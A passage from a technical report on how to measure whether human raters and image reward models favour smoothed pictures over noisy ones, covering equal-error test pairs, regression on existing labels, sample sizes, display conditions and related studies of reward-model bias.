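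The curves also predict how raters would choose between the blurred and noisy copies. At an error of 50, the log-odds of beating the original are ln(0.4/0.6) = −0.41 for blur and ln(0.3/0.7) = −0.85 for noise. Under the Bradley–Terry rule, the difference of 0.44 means the blurred copy should beat the noisy one about 61% of the time. A few direct comparisons can check this. If the real figure is far from 61%, the raters aren't judging all the pictures on a single scale, and a reward model that gives each picture one number can't reproduce their choices.

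Di Claudio, Giannitrapani and Jacovitti (2022), in *Full-Reference Calibration-Free Image Quality Assessment*, also express other damage as an equivalent amount of blur. They start from a formula for how bad Gaussian blur looks:

quality loss = 100 × (1 − 1/√(1 + (b/2.5)²))

Here b is the spread of the blur as it reaches the eye, in arcminutes (sixtieths of a degree). For a noisy or compressed picture, b is the spread of the blur that would give the same value on an existing quality measure. The result therefore depends on how that measure weighs blur against noise. A tester who wants to know how raters weigh them still has to ask raters.

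The formula's penalty for blur also depends on viewing distance. When each pixel covers one arcminute, as on a 32-inch 4K screen about 70 centimetres away, a blur with a spread of five pixels lowers the score by 55 points out of 100. At twice that distance, the same blur lowers it by 29. Raters who work at home on their own screens could therefore produce different curves from the same pictures.

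### Flat and rising curves

If the blur curve stays at 50%, raters probably don't notice the lost detail, and a generator that learns from their choices neither gains nor loses by smoothing. If the curve rises to 60%, smoothing raises the fitted reward by about 0.41, as calculated earlier, and training will push the generator towards smoothing.

A rising blur curve is especially strong evidence of smoothing bias, because accuracy can't explain why someone prefers a damaged copy to the original. This holds only if the original is clean. If it contains camera noise, a light blur may bring it closer to the real scene, and raters who prefer the blurred copy may be right.

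A flat curve can also hide disagreement. Suppose half the raters choose the blurred copy 90% of the time and the other half choose it 10% of the time. The win rate is 50%, the same as if everyone guessed. Showing each rater the same pair twice distinguishes the two cases, since guessers will repeat their choice 50% of the time and raters with these preferences will repeat it 82% of the time. The tester can also show three pictures, two identical, and ask which is different. People who can't see the change will be right about a third of the time.

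### Levels that don't match

Software for damaging pictures often has five numbered levels, but level 3 blur and level 3 noise may not damage a picture equally. *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* (2026) measured the effect of such levels on photographs from COCO, a large collection of everyday scenes. The table shows the PSNR (lower means more error) for two families of settings. One follows KADID-10k, a dataset of damaged pictures with human ratings, and the other follows ImageNet-C, a stress test for image-recognition systems.

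| Level | KADID-10k blur | KADID-10k white noise | ImageNet-C Gaussian blur | ImageNet-C Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0 | 30.2 | 27.5 | 22.3 |
| 2 | 35.6 | 27.3 | 24.3 | 19.0 |
| 3 | 27.4 | 25.5 | 22.9 | 15.8 |
| 4 | 24.2 | 23.4 | 21.9 | 13.1 |
| 5 | 21.3 | 20.5 | 20.8 | 10.6 |

At level 5 of the ImageNet-C settings, the noise has about ten times the squared error of the blur. A rater who cared only about squared error would choose the blurred picture and seem to have a strong smoothing bias.

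The 50.0 in the first row is the ceiling value, which means the picture has no measurable change. The weakest blur listed in *DistortBench* (2026) has a spread of only 0.1 pixels. A Gaussian filter that narrow gives the neighbouring pixel a weight of about e^−50, so the output is the same as the input. In the taxonomy paper's measurements, impulse noise, which turns scattered pixels black or white, is also at the ceiling on all five levels. A tester who relied on those level numbers would be comparing identical pictures and might conclude that raters don't mind impulse noise.

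Evenly spaced settings don't make blur and noise equally severe. *Learning Ordinal Degradation Representations with Textual Priors for Diffusion-Based Blind Image Super-Resolution* (2025) measured severity with LPIPS, a neural-network distance between images. At the midpoint of the range of settings, the normalised severity was 0.72 for Gaussian blur and 0.51 for Gaussian noise. The tester should choose levels by measured error and make each series run from invisible to obvious.

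To train a model that scores picture quality, Xie, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Q-Hawkeye*, paired each training picture with a damaged copy and checked that the damage was visible. They chose noise, blur, JPEG compression or darkening at random and applied it at a fixed strength. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that accepts images, judged whether the two versions visibly differed, and human experts reviewed the pairs it couldn't reliably tell apart. If the experts saw no difference either, the researchers chose another kind of damage and tried again.

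This check shows that people can see the damage, but not which version they prefer. The part of the training that uses the pairs also rewards the model for responding differently to the two versions, without specifying which should score higher. Xie and colleagues added this part because existing models gave some damaged pictures scores close to those of fairly clean ones, which this report calls a flat curve.

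Replacing the failed pairs could distort a comparison between blur and noise. Xie and colleagues give the example of a pair that fails because the photograph was already blurred before blur was applied. Such photographs would tend to be given another kind of damage instead, so the originals in the blur pairs would be mostly sharp. When testing two series, it is better to drop the photograph from both.

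### Kinds of noise and blur

White noise is easy to make but unlike most noise in photographs. Its values are independent from pixel to pixel, so much of it is too fine for the eye to see well. In the model of vision that Di Claudio and colleagues use, sensitivity peaks at about 8.5 cycles per degree and is very low at 30, the finest pattern that the screen can show at the standard distance. White noise spreads its energy evenly over all the patterns that the screen can show, and only about a fifth of that energy lies below 15 cycles per degree. Coarser noise with the same variance has more of its energy where the eye is sensitive. Raters might therefore tolerate white noise but reject camera noise with the same squared error.

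*TAMPERE IMAGE DATABASE 2013 TID2013, version 1.0*, the documentation for the TID2013 dataset, lists several alternatives, including noise that is stronger in the colours than in the brightness and noise that spreads across neighbouring pixels. *Learn to Evaluate Image Perceptual Quality Blindly from Statistics of Self-similarity* (Xue, Mou and Zhang, 2015) describes another dataset, CSIQ, which contains white noise and pink noise (noise that is stronger at coarse scales). Film-like grain deserves its own series, since raters may accept it as a deliberate style.

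A tester can also photograph real noise. Draper and Taylor (2020), in *A Survey on the Visual Perceptions of Gaussian Noise Filtering on Photography*, took two pictures of each scene in low light. They shot the clean one at a low sensitivity, ISO 200 to 600, with an exposure of one to five seconds, and raised the sensitivity to about ISO 20,000 or more for the noisy one. With this method, anything that moves between the two shots will count as error.

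The choice of blur matters just as much. Gaussian blur softens both the jumper's knit and its outline, and people readily notice soft outlines. An edge-preserving denoiser can remove the knit and leave the outline crisp. Raters who reject the Gaussian blur may still like the denoiser's result, which is closer to the flattened skin and foliage that concern developers. The tester should therefore make one lost-detail series with each method.

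For the denoiser series, the tester runs the program on the clean reference at increasing strength, then measures g and s² in small windows to check that the program only removes detail. KADID-10k's "denoise" category doesn't isolate lost detail. Lin, Hosu and Saupe (2020) explain in *DeepFL-IQA* that they made these pictures by adding white noise and then running a neural denoiser on each colour channel. The pictures can therefore lose detail and still contain some noise.

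### Traces of processing

Raters and reward models can also react to differences that the tester didn't intend. If the software saves only the damaged copy as a JPEG, that copy has compression artefacts and the original doesn't. Resizing only one image in a pair, or converting only its colours, has a similar effect. Testers can avoid this by sending the original through the same steps with the damage set to zero. Many reward models also shrink their input, which can remove fine noise before scoring.

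Noise can also change colour and brightness. Adding separate random values to the red, green and blue channels produces coloured speckle, while blur leaves flat areas the same colour. Using the same values in all three channels keeps the speckle grey. In a pure black area, noise can only make pixels brighter, because the software sets negative values to zero. With a standard deviation of 25, this raises the average brightness there by about 10 levels, so raters may be reacting to grey shadows instead of grain. Using reference images without very dark or very bright areas avoids this problem.

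If the tester both blurs a picture and adds noise to it, the order affects the result, because blurring after adding the noise removes much of it.

### What human ratings show

KADID-10k allows a rough comparison of blur and noise. Lin and colleagues took 81 photographs and damaged each in 25 ways at five levels, which gave 10,125 pictures. They collected 30 ratings for each picture from a pool of 2,209 crowd workers. The workers saw each damaged picture beside its original and rated the damage from 1 ("very annoying") to 5 ("imperceptible").

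The researchers adjusted the settings by eye, on a few pictures, to spread ratings evenly across the five levels. They therefore intended blur and noise at the same level to look about equally bad. If they succeeded, the PSNR figures in the earlier table imply that people tolerated more squared error from noise than from blur, which counts against a general preference for smoothness. The noise had about 50% more squared error at level 3 and about 20% more at levels 4 and 5.

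The size of the estimate is uncertain because it uses intended ratings instead of actual ones and the error figures come from different photographs. A tester can improve it by measuring the error in the KADID-10k pictures and using their published scores.

The design also makes a preference for smoothness hard to detect. The scale stops at "imperceptible", so workers who preferred the blurred picture had no way to report it. Workers also had to score above 70% on a quiz, and the researchers had chosen the correct answers partly from the damage settings, so someone who liked strong smoothing might have failed.

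LPIPS, a neural network measure fitted to people's choices about which of two damaged patches was closer to an original, provides indirect evidence in the same direction. In the COCO measurements, Gaussian noise with a PSNR of 22.3 decibels had an LPIPS distance of 0.33, while out-of-focus blur with nearly the same PSNR had a distance of 0.43. Noise reached 0.42 only at 19.0 decibels, with about twice the squared error of that blur. LPIPS therefore penalises blur more heavily, relative to noise, than squared error does. However, these distances are the network's estimates, not a direct record of what people chose.

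In both cases, raters could see the original and were asked to judge faithfulness or damage. The results are evidence against the idea that people always mind noise more than lost detail. They don't rule out a bias toward smoothed outputs among raters who can't see the original.

The other two large datasets need more care. LIVE, the dataset used in the VIF tests, contains five kinds of damage at four or five levels, according to Xue and colleagues. Because its raters judged blur and noise separately, any gap between the blur and noise curves depends on how the researchers put the experiments on one scale. TID2013 is better suited because its blur and noise levels already match in error. A tester can average the human scores at each level and plot both curves, though these will show how close raters thought the images were to the original, not which images they preferred. The TID2008 raters'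 lukewarm view of denoised pictures is also evidence against a general liking for smoothness.

Draper and Taylor found weak evidence in the other direction. They applied five noise filters to one noisy street photograph and asked each student to rate one of the filtered versions against the clean photograph, with 5 meaning equal quality and 10 meaning far better. They received 86 usable responses. The filter that blurred most, Adobe Lightroom's denoiser at full strength, had the highest average rating, 5.0. A simple averaging filter that left much of the noise had the lowest, 3.6.

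The differences could easily have arisen by chance (p = 0.289), and the median was 4 for both of those filters. About 10% of the students rated a filtered picture above the clean one. These students may have liked the smoothness, but Draper and Taylor think they more likely took the top of the scale to mean equal quality. A forced choice between the two pictures would have avoided this ambiguity.

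Draper and Taylor also found that students who gave higher average scores in a practice round scored the two blurriest filters higher. They suggest that some people may like blur. But the practice average included scores for an unfiltered noisy picture and a clean one, so a high average may only mean that a student gives high scores to everything.

### A probe of automatic measures

Tiwari, Subrahmanyam and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Visual Translation*, ran a test of automatic measures that resembles the two-series design. They wanted to know whether the usual quality measures suit the blurry pictures that AI systems reconstruct from recordings of brain activity. They damaged the original pictures in six ways (blur, noise, shrinking, JPEG compression, faded colour and a sideways shift), each at four levels, and calculated the rank correlation between each measure's score and the level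 of damage. A high value means the score falls consistently as the damage grows.

| Measure | Blur | Noise |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 0.738 | 0.968 |
| SSIM | 0.720 | 0.914 |
| Similarity of edges | 0.947 | 0.905 |
| CLIP | 0.934 | 0.823 |
| SigLIP | 0.915 | 0.890 |

CLIP and SigLIP are neural networks that match pictures with text. Here they measure how similar a damaged picture is to its original. Their results come from a sample of 64, compared with 1,085 for the other measures.

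In the first row, squared error has a lower correlation for blur than for noise because the error from blur depends on how much detail the picture had. A strong blur on a plain picture can cause less error than a weak blur on a busy one, which lowers the correlation even if the error rises steadily as each picture is blurred more. A given amount of noise adds about the same error to every picture, so squared error reaches the highest correlation possible with many pictures at each of four levels, which is √(15/16), or 0.968. The lower correlation for blur therefore does not show that squared error overlooks it.

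CLIP's scores tracked the level of blur more consistently than the level of noise, so in this test it did detect lost detail. But rank correlation measures only the order of the scores. A measure that fell by 0.01 points for each level of blur and by 1 point for each level of noise could have the same correlation for both, and a generator trained on it would receive almost no penalty for blurring. The levels of blur and noise may also differ in error, so the correlations can't show how much blur would lower the score as much as a given amount of noise.

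*APEX* (2026) has a similar limitation. Its annotators rated damaged pictures against their originals at five severities, and the paper used the average ratings to calculate rank correlations with automatic measures. The average rating and error for each level of blur and noise would be more useful for comparing the two.

The six-damage results don't include ImageReward, a reward model for pictures generated from written prompts, so Tiwari and colleagues give no separate figures for its response to blur and noise. They tested it instead on the reconstructions from brain activity, where its scores had a rank correlation of 0.309 with the similarity between machine-written captions of the original and the reconstruction. A reconstruction can lose detail, contain artefacts and show the wrong object all at once, so we can't tell from this correlation how ImageReward treats lost detail.

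## Measuring the bias in human labels

The two-series test measures how one group of raters responds to lost detail and noise. Developers also need to measure smoothing bias in the labels they train on, which may come from other people working with different instructions and screens and under more time pressure. They can do this by mixing controlled pairs into the annotators' ordinary work or by analysing existing labels.

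### Seeding the annotation queue

A seeded pair is a controlled pair, here an equal-error pair, placed among annotators' usual comparisons. Annotators don't know which pairs are seeded, so they treat them like any others. A win rate well above 50% for the smoother version indicates a bias towards smoothing, relative to the chosen error measure, and a rate well below 50% indicates the opposite bias.

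Researchers already add check questions to rating queues to catch careless raters. *Toward Bridging the Simulated-to-Real Gap* (2018) compared programs that increase a picture's resolution. It randomly mixed check pairs, built from true pictures and results with severe artefacts, into sessions of forced choices, and discarded any session in which the observer failed more than one check.

A smoothing test can use the same method but not the pass mark, because an equal-error pair has no right answer. Discarding annotators who chose "wrongly" would remove the preference that the tester wants to measure. Ordinary checks can also skew the sample. If every check compares a clean picture with a noisy one, annotators who don't mind noise will fail more often, and the remaining annotators will dislike noise more than the original group did.

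Seeds should match the rest of the queue in subject, size and file format. For a text-to-image system, the tester can make both versions from one of the system's detailed outputs. Two versions of one picture may still stand out when the other comparisons show two different pictures, so seeds should be rare. If they make up 2% of the queue, a test with 783 seeds needs about 39,000 comparisons in total. The tester should also randomise which version appears on the left and keep the seeds out of the training data.

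### Estimating the bias from existing labels

Seeds can't reveal anything about labels that annotators have already produced, and artificial blur and speckle may not resemble what a generator does. The other route is to regress existing labels on measured differences between the two outputs:

logit P(A preferred) = b_s × (S_A − S_B) − b_e × (E_A − E_B) + b_p × p

The logit is the log-odds. S is an output's smoothness, which can be 1 − g, the share of the reference's fine detail that the output has lost. E is the output's error. The last term allows for a habit of choosing one side of the screen, where p is +1 if A is on the left and −1 if it is on the right. This is in effect the Bradley–Terry rule with a short formula in place of a learned score.

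If b_s is positive, raters favour the smoother of two equally accurate outputs. If it is negative, they favour the one with more real detail, even though it must also contain more added variation to have the same error. The ratio b_s / b_e is the exchange rate, here per unit of smoothness.

Suppose the regression gives b_s = 0.8 and b_e = 0.02, so the exchange rate is 0.8 / 0.02 = 40. Picture A has lost half its fine detail and picture B has lost none, a difference in smoothness of 0.5. Raters should then prefer A until its squared error exceeds B's by 0.5 × 40 = 20 units, at which point they should be indifferent.

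| Extra error in A | Log-odds of choosing A | Chance that A wins |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 10 | 0.2 | 55% |
| 20 | 0 | 50% |
| 40 | −0.4 | 40% |

The ratio is only useful if b_e is clearly above zero. If raters barely respond to error, a tiny change in b_e can move the ratio from 40 to 400. The tester should also report b_s on its own, with confidence intervals for both.

Chatbot leaderboards already use this kind of regression. In *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang added differences in length and formatting to the Bradley–Terry model that ranks chatbots by visitors' votes. *VisionArena* (2024) extends the method to conversations about images and adds a term for how specific an answer is. The coefficients may not carry over from one set of labels to another. In *RSI Arena* (2026), the coefficient for length was 0.17 in one stage of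 voting (95% interval −0.04 to 0.37) and 0.39 in the other (0.24 to 0.56). The intervals overlap, so the difference could be due to chance, but a tester should still estimate the coefficients from the labels being tested.

These leaderboard models also give every chatbot its own coefficient, and a smoothing regression should do the same for image generators. A generator that makes smooth pictures may also draw better hands, and without separate coefficients, raters' preference for good hands would look like a preference for smoothness. However, these coefficients also absorb any smoothing that a generator applies equally to all its pictures, so it is worth fitting the model with and without them.

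The formula assumes that each further loss of detail has the same effect, which may be wrong. In the made-up curves of the previous section, the exchange rate per unit of smoothness is 50 at a 30% win rate and about 35 at a 40% win rate. *Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference* (2026), an audit of automatic image scorers, warns that even the sign of a straight-line slope can depend on which part of a curved response the samples cover. Raters who like a little smoothing but dislike heavy smoothing would give a positive b_s in a dataset of lightly smoothed pictures and a negative one in a dataset of heavily smoothed pictures.

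The regression's most serious restriction is that it needs a reference for every pair. Datasets of restored or compressed pictures often include references, but datasets of pictures generated from written prompts don't. Without a reference there is no error term, so b_s would combine smoothing bias with the effects of every other difference between smooth and detailed pictures.

### When smoothness and error move together

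In restoration data, the smoother output is often the more accurate one. Take an extreme case, in which each unit of smoothness always comes with 40 units less error. The difference in error is then −40 times the difference in smoothness, and the formula (leaving out position) collapses to

logit P(A preferred) = (b_s + 40 × b_e) × (S_A − S_B)

The labels determine only the sum in brackets. If it is 1.6, the raters might have b_s = 0.8 and b_e = 0.02, which is a bias towards smoothness. They might have b_s = 0 and b_e = 0.04, so that they care only about accuracy. Or they might have b_s = −0.4 and b_e = 0.05, a bias against smoothness that is hidden by their concern for accuracy. All three groups would produce the same labels, so collecting more labels wouldn't distinguish between them.

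The two differences are rarely perfectly correlated in real data, but a strong correlation is nearly as bad. The variance of each estimate grows by a factor of 1/(1 − r²), where r is the correlation between the two differences. At r = 0.95, the tester needs about ten times as many pairs for the same precision.

Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, faced this problem with 137,293 votes from Compar:IA, the French government's chatbot arena. They estimated how the odds of winning changed with a one-standard-deviation difference in each formatting feature, first alone and then alongside others.

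| Feature | Alone | With other formatting | With length and language too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold text | +27.0% | +19.0% | +11.0% |
| Headers | +22.3% | +9.1% | +6.8% |
| Lists | +16.8% | +6.6% | +1.7% |

The last column comes from a slightly smaller set of votes, on which the formatting-only figure for bold was 20.4%, so the change of sample explains little of the fall. Long answers tend to contain more lists and bold text, and when a feature enters the model alone, its estimate includes the effects of whatever usually accompanies it. Zilinskas and colleagues warn against reading either formatting estimate as a feature's own contribution. The same warning applies to b_s when it is estimated from data in which smoothness and accuracy are correlated.

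Equal-error pairs solve the problem because their difference in error is zero, so the b_e term vanishes and the win rate depends only on b_s and screen position. Pairs with the same detail gain but different amounts of noise isolate b_e in the same way. Suppose the smoother picture wins 60% of equal-error comparisons in which the smoothness differs by 0.5, and the less noisy picture wins 60% of equal-gain comparisons in which the error differs by 20. The log-odds are 0.41 in both cases, so the exchange rate is (0.41/0.5) ÷ (0.41/20) = 40. A tester can add labels for both kinds of pairs to the existing labels and fit them all together, provided that the same kind of annotators judge them.

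Controlled pairs also account for causes that nobody measured. Li and colleagues point out that their analysis is observational, so if a chatbot that explains its reasoning writes an answer that is both longer and better, the regression would overstate the effect of length. They call for randomised trials. Making both versions from one picture comes close to such a trial, because the subject, composition and quality of the drawing are the same in both.

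### How many comparisons a test needs

Suppose the smoother version really wins 55% of the time. A tester who wants an 80% chance of detecting this, with a two-sided test at the 5% level, needs

n = [(1.96 × 0.5 + 0.842 × √(0.55 × 0.45)) / 0.05]² ≈ 783

independent pairs. A true win rate of 60% would need only about 194 pairs, and one of 52% about 4,900. The test should be two-sided because raters may turn out to prefer the noisier version. A result of exactly 50% from 783 pairs doesn't prove that there is no bias either, since the 95% interval runs from about 46.5% to 53.5%.

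Judgements by the same rater are not independent, because a rater who dislikes grain will dislike it in every pair. If each rater judges m pairs and the correlation between two choices by the same rater is ρ, the tester needs 1 + (m − 1)ρ times as many judgements. With 20 pairs per rater and a modest ρ of 0.05, the factor is 1.95, so the test needs about 1,530 judgements from 77 people. Reusing source pictures has the same effect, because raters' choices also depend on what the picture shows. They may prefer a noisy face to a blurred one every time, but usually prefer a blurred lawn to a noisy one.

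Many published analyses handle only part of this. Zilinskas and colleagues computed confidence intervals by resampling individual votes, and acknowledge that this ignores repeat visits by the same user. In *Verifiable Visual Rewards Transfer from Synthetic Scenes to Natural Prompts* (2026), three annotators judged the same 400 pairs of images, and the researchers averaged the three votes for each prompt before resampling the prompts. That deals properly with repeated pictures, but three people can't show how much raters in general differ, however many pictures they judge. A smoothing test should resample both raters and source pictures, or fit a model with a random effect for each.

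Some researchers reduce several votes to one majority label. *From Structural Feedback to Prompt Policies* (2026), for example, combines the choices of 15 annotators into a win, tie or loss for each prompt. This is reasonable for deciding which of two systems people like better, but it exaggerates a small bias. If 15 independent raters each choose the smoother picture 55% of the time, the majority will choose it in about 65% of pairs. A reward model trained on the individual votes would learn a score difference of 0.20, while one trained on the majority labels would learn 0.63. The tester should therefore measure the bias in the individual votes, and also in the majority labels if the developer trains on those.

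### Ties

The way ties are counted can also change the result. Suppose that in 1,000 comparisons, raters choose the smoother picture 330 times, choose the other 270 times, and call 400 a tie. Dropping the ties gives a win rate of 55%, while counting each tie as half a vote gives 53%. The French study dropped ties and the visual-rewards study split them. Either method is acceptable, but the tester should publish all three counts. When predicting what a reward model will learn, the tester should handle ties the way the model's developer does.

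It is less clear whether to offer a tie at all. *A practical guide and software for analysing pairwise comparison experiments* (2017) reports a simulation of 10,000 experiments in which observers chose "no preference" whenever the difference fell below a threshold. Splitting those votes between the two options gave narrower confidence intervals but underestimated the real differences. Seeded pairs have to use the same buttons as the rest of the queue, so they can offer a tie only if the other pairs do. In a study run separately from the queue, a forced choice is better at revealing a weak preference, but the tester then can't tell indifference from disagreement without repeating pairs.

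### Display size

A small preview can completely hide a loss of detail. If a website shrinks a picture from 2,048 pixels wide to 512, the finest pattern the preview can show repeats every two preview pixels, or every eight original pixels. A knit that repeats every six original pixels disappears from the previews of both the detailed version and the smoothed one. Shrinking also reduces white noise, since averaging each block of 4 by 4 pixels cuts a noise variance of 25 to about 1.6, but coarse, blotchy noise largely survives. An annotator working from previews could therefore see the noise in one picture and miss the lost detail in the other, and the labels would favour smoothness for that reason alone.

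In *KonX*, Wiedemann, Hosu and colleagues (2022) measured how much presentation size affects ratings. They showed 420 pictures at three sizes to 18 freelancers with a background in photography or graphic design, and each freelancer rated every picture twice at each size. The rank correlation between the average ratings was 0.97 when one size was twice the other and 0.93 when it was four times as large. The ranking therefore changed only a little, but the pictures mostly showed different subjects and varied widely in quality. Size should have more effect on how people rank two versions of one picture that differ only in fine detail.

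Wiedemann and colleagues also made sure that each image pixel covered exactly one screen pixel. Browsers don't do this by default on many modern displays, where an image pixel may be up to three screen pixels wide and three high.

The viewer's eyesight sets another limit. Ashraf, Chapiro and Mantiuk (2025), in *Resolution limit of the eye*, moved a display towards and away from 18 observers and found that they could resolve high-contrast black-and-white patterns up to an average of 94 pixels per degree of vision. An ordinary desktop monitor with 96 pixels per inch shows about 40 pixels per degree at 60 centimetres, so a viewer can see single-pixel detail if the contrast is high enough. A phone with 460 pixels per inch held at 30 centimetres shows about 95, which is roughly the average observer's limit for high-contrast detail, and gentle texture becomes invisible at fewer pixels per degree.

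At a minimum, a tester can follow *CSFlow* (2026), which asked participants to use a laptop or larger screen and showed all images at their full 512 by 512 pixels. It is better to record the screen and window size with each vote and to show some seeds at two sizes. If the preference for smoothness disappears when the pictures are larger, the annotators weren't seeing the lost detail at the smaller size. *Subjective Image Quality Assessment with Boosted Triplet Comparisons* (Men, Lin and colleagues, 2021) went further by enlarging pictures, making them flicker or amplifying their faults. These methods generally helped crowd workers tell versions apart, including versions with lens blur or noise. They are good for checking whether there is a difference to see, but the resulting choices don't represent ordinary viewing.

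### A model design: attractive faces

*Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett, 2026) traces a bias towards attractive faces from human choices to reward models. It does not measure smoothing, but much of its design would suit a smoothing test.

They recruited 51 people online and kept 47 after excluding those who gave incomplete responses or withdrew consent. Each participant ranked 20 sets of four faces. The instructions described all the faces as AI-generated, but half were real photographs from CelebA-HQ, a collection of celebrity portraits. Some participants ranked the images by "image fidelity/quality" and others by "aesthetic preference". Afterwards, the participants rated every face from 0 to 100 for attractiveness, trustworthiness and familiarity.

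The main analysis used only the two real photographs in each set. Mannering and colleagues assumed these had comparable fidelity, so a consistent preference for the more attractive face would have to come from something other than image quality. For each ranking, they subtracted the attractiveness rating of the lower-ranked photograph from that of the higher-ranked one. They then averaged these differences for each participant, which avoids treating 20 rankings by one person as 20 independent observations.

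The average difference was above zero with both instructions (one-sided Wilcoxon signed-rank tests, p = 0.0018 for fidelity and p = 0.0006 for aesthetic preference), so people ranked the faces they found attractive more highly even when asked about image quality. The difference was larger with the aesthetic wording (one-sided Mann–Whitney test, p = 0.028), but the evidence for this effect of wording is weaker, since a two-sided test would give a p-value of about 0.056. Trustworthy-looking faces also ranked higher, though the evidence was weaker, and familiarity had no significant effect.

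To see how this could affect a leaderboard, Mannering and colleagues used the participants' choices to simulate 10,000 contests under Elo, a rating system from chess. They picked the less attractive real photographs, with an average attractiveness rating of 34.1, and the more attractive generated faces, with an average of 67.9. The generated faces finished about 124 points ahead, equivalent to winning about 67% of comparisons. When they reversed the selection, the real photographs led by only 12 points, but the gap in attractiveness was also much smaller (63.5 against 53.7). They chose these match-ups to show a weakness, so the 124-point lead isn't an estimate of the distortion in any existing leaderboard.

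They then tested whether reward models had the same bias. They used an image-editing network to change each of 40 facial attributes separately in 100 portraits, at four random strengths, which produced 16,000 images. "Attractive" was the attribute whose strength correlated most closely with the score for four of the five reward models trained on human preferences: HPSv2.1 (0.68), PickScore (0.64), HPSv3 (0.52) and MPS (0.49). For ImageReward it came fourth, at 0.30. It wasn't among the top five attributes for either of two scorers that had no training on human preferences. Such controls would also be useful in a smoothing test, because they help show whether a bias comes from the preference labels or from the underlying network.

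The bias can also affect what a generator produces. The researchers asked one image generator for an unattractive face and adjusted its starting noise to raise the HPSv2.1 score. The average attractiveness of the results, as predicted by another network, rose from 0.15 to 0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1.

A smoothing test should avoid two weaknesses in the study. First, participants rated attractiveness after ranking the same faces, so their rankings may have influenced their ratings. A smoothing test can measure detail gain from the pictures instead. Second, the study relies on an assumption of comparable fidelity. This is plausible for portraits from one collection, and none of the real photographs carried the dataset's "blurry" label, but photographs without that label can still differ in sharpness. A smoothing test needs equal-error pairs because it has to control for such differences.

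Mannering and colleagues acknowledge that the edits may also have changed more than the attribute they targeted. But they found a correlation of 0.35 between attractiveness and HPSv3 scores on unedited photographs, which supports their conclusion without relying on the edits. Still, smooth skin may itself make a face attractive. In the study's opening example, four reward models gave a higher score to an attractive face with visible artefacts, including overly smoothed skin, than to an unattractive one from a much newer generator. That pair doesn't show how much of the difference in scores came from the face and how much from the smoothing.

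The wording effect matters for smoothing because annotators answered different questions for different datasets. For Pick-a-Pic, the dataset used to train PickScore, they chose the image they personally preferred. The instructions for ImageReward's dataset put more weight on fidelity, and ImageReward showed the weakest attractiveness bias, although the reward models also differ in other ways. A tester can run the same seeds with both kinds of instruction. Asking about fidelity might make annotators more forgiving of noise, but it can't help them notice missing detail if they never see the reference.

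### Comparing two preference datasets

In *Follow-Your-Preference++*, Yuan, Shen and colleagues (2026) looked for bias in existing labels without a regression. They studied inpainting, in which a program fills in a missing part of a picture. They used reward models to choose the best and worst of 16 attempts at each picture, then trained two inpainting programs on those pairs. Training with HPSv2 led to bright pictures with vivid colours and complex, detailed compositions, while training with PickScore led to dimmer, plainer ones with muted colours.

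To find out why, they took 1,000 pairs from each reward model's training dataset, HPDv2 for HPSv2 and Pick-a-Pic for PickScore. They had OpenAI's GPT-4 score the preferred and rejected pictures for brightness, composition and colour.

| Dataset | Attribute | Preferred | Rejected | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPDv2 | Brightness | 40.641 | 39.236 | 1.405 |
| HPDv2 | Composition | 45.208 | 41.560 | 3.648 |
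| HPDv2 | Colour | 42.340 | 38.269 | 4.071 |
| Pick-a-Pic | Brightness | 42.421 | 42.415 | 0.006 |
| Pick-a-Pic | Composition | 46.144 | 45.899 | 0.245 |
| Pick-a-Pic | Colour | 43.943 | 44.137 | −0.194 |

The HPDv2 figures fit HPSv2's behaviour well. The Pick-a-Pic figures explain PickScore's less well, because differences near zero suggest indifference, not a preference for dim and plain pictures. Calling PickScore's effect "opposite" may only mean that it was less than HPSv2's. Yuan and colleagues scored the trained programs' outputs for the same three attributes, but that comparison doesn't include the programs before training, so it can't show whether PickScore made their pictures plainer or left them unchanged. The gap between the two reward models also depended heavily on the program. For composition, it was 8.0 points with one (83.0 against 75.0) and 1.0 with the other (74.5 against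 73.5).

Composition is the attribute closest to smoothness, and on that evidence HPDv2's annotators leaned towards richer pictures, which counts mildly against a smoothing bias. But a complex composition isn't the same as fine texture, since a crowded street scene can still have waxy surfaces. The comparison also doesn't control for accuracy or how well each picture matched its prompt.

The scores may be biased. If GPT-4 gives higher marks for composition and colour to any picture it favours overall, and tends to favour the same pictures as the annotators, the preferred pictures would get higher marks even if their composition and colour were no better. Yuan and colleagues checked GPT-4 against volunteers on 500 pairs of inpainted pictures and found 86% agreement, compared with 82% for HPSv2 and 80% for PickScore. This suggests that GPT-4 predicts preferences well, but it doesn't rule out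 a shared bias, because sharing the volunteers' bias would also increase GPT-4's agreement with them.

They also scored the trained programs' outputs with Qwen3-VL, an open model from another developer. HPSv2 again ranked above PickScore on every attribute, though the gaps were smaller. This agreement makes it less likely that the result comes from a quirk of GPT-4, but both models may have learned similar preferences from similar data. The comparison of the two datasets used only GPT-4.

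Earlier work with a related model gives mixed evidence on the risk. *What Makes a Good Generated Image?* (Parthasarathy, Collins and Stephenson, 2025) compared GPT-4o's judgements of image pairs with those of more than 40 human raters. The correlations for individual attributes ranged from 0.34 for style to 0.50 for whether the picture contained the right objects, so GPT-4o's judgements were a rough guide to the human ones. But its judgements of different attributes were only weakly related to each other, much less so than the human ones. This is evidence that it doesn't raise its scores for every attribute when it favours a picture overall.

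A tester can avoid much of this uncertainty. They can easily calculate average brightness and colour saturation from the pixels, without a judge. Before using a model to score smoothness, they can check it on pictures with known detail gain and noise. If its scores don't follow the gain, or if they change when only the noise changes, it isn't fit to measure smoothing bias in human labels.

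## Putting the pairs to a reward model

After measuring a win rate from human annotators on a set of controlled pairs, a tester can run the same pairs through the reward model trained on those annotators' preferences. The model scores one picture at a time, so the tester scores both pictures in each pair and subtracts one score from the other. Comparing the model's win rate with the human one shows how much of a smoothing bias the model could have inherited from people and how much must have another cause.

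### From scores to win rates

As Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023) explain in *Pick-a-Pic*, PickScore uses one network to turn the text prompt into a vector (a list of numbers) and another to do the same for the picture. The score is

score = (text vector · image vector) × T

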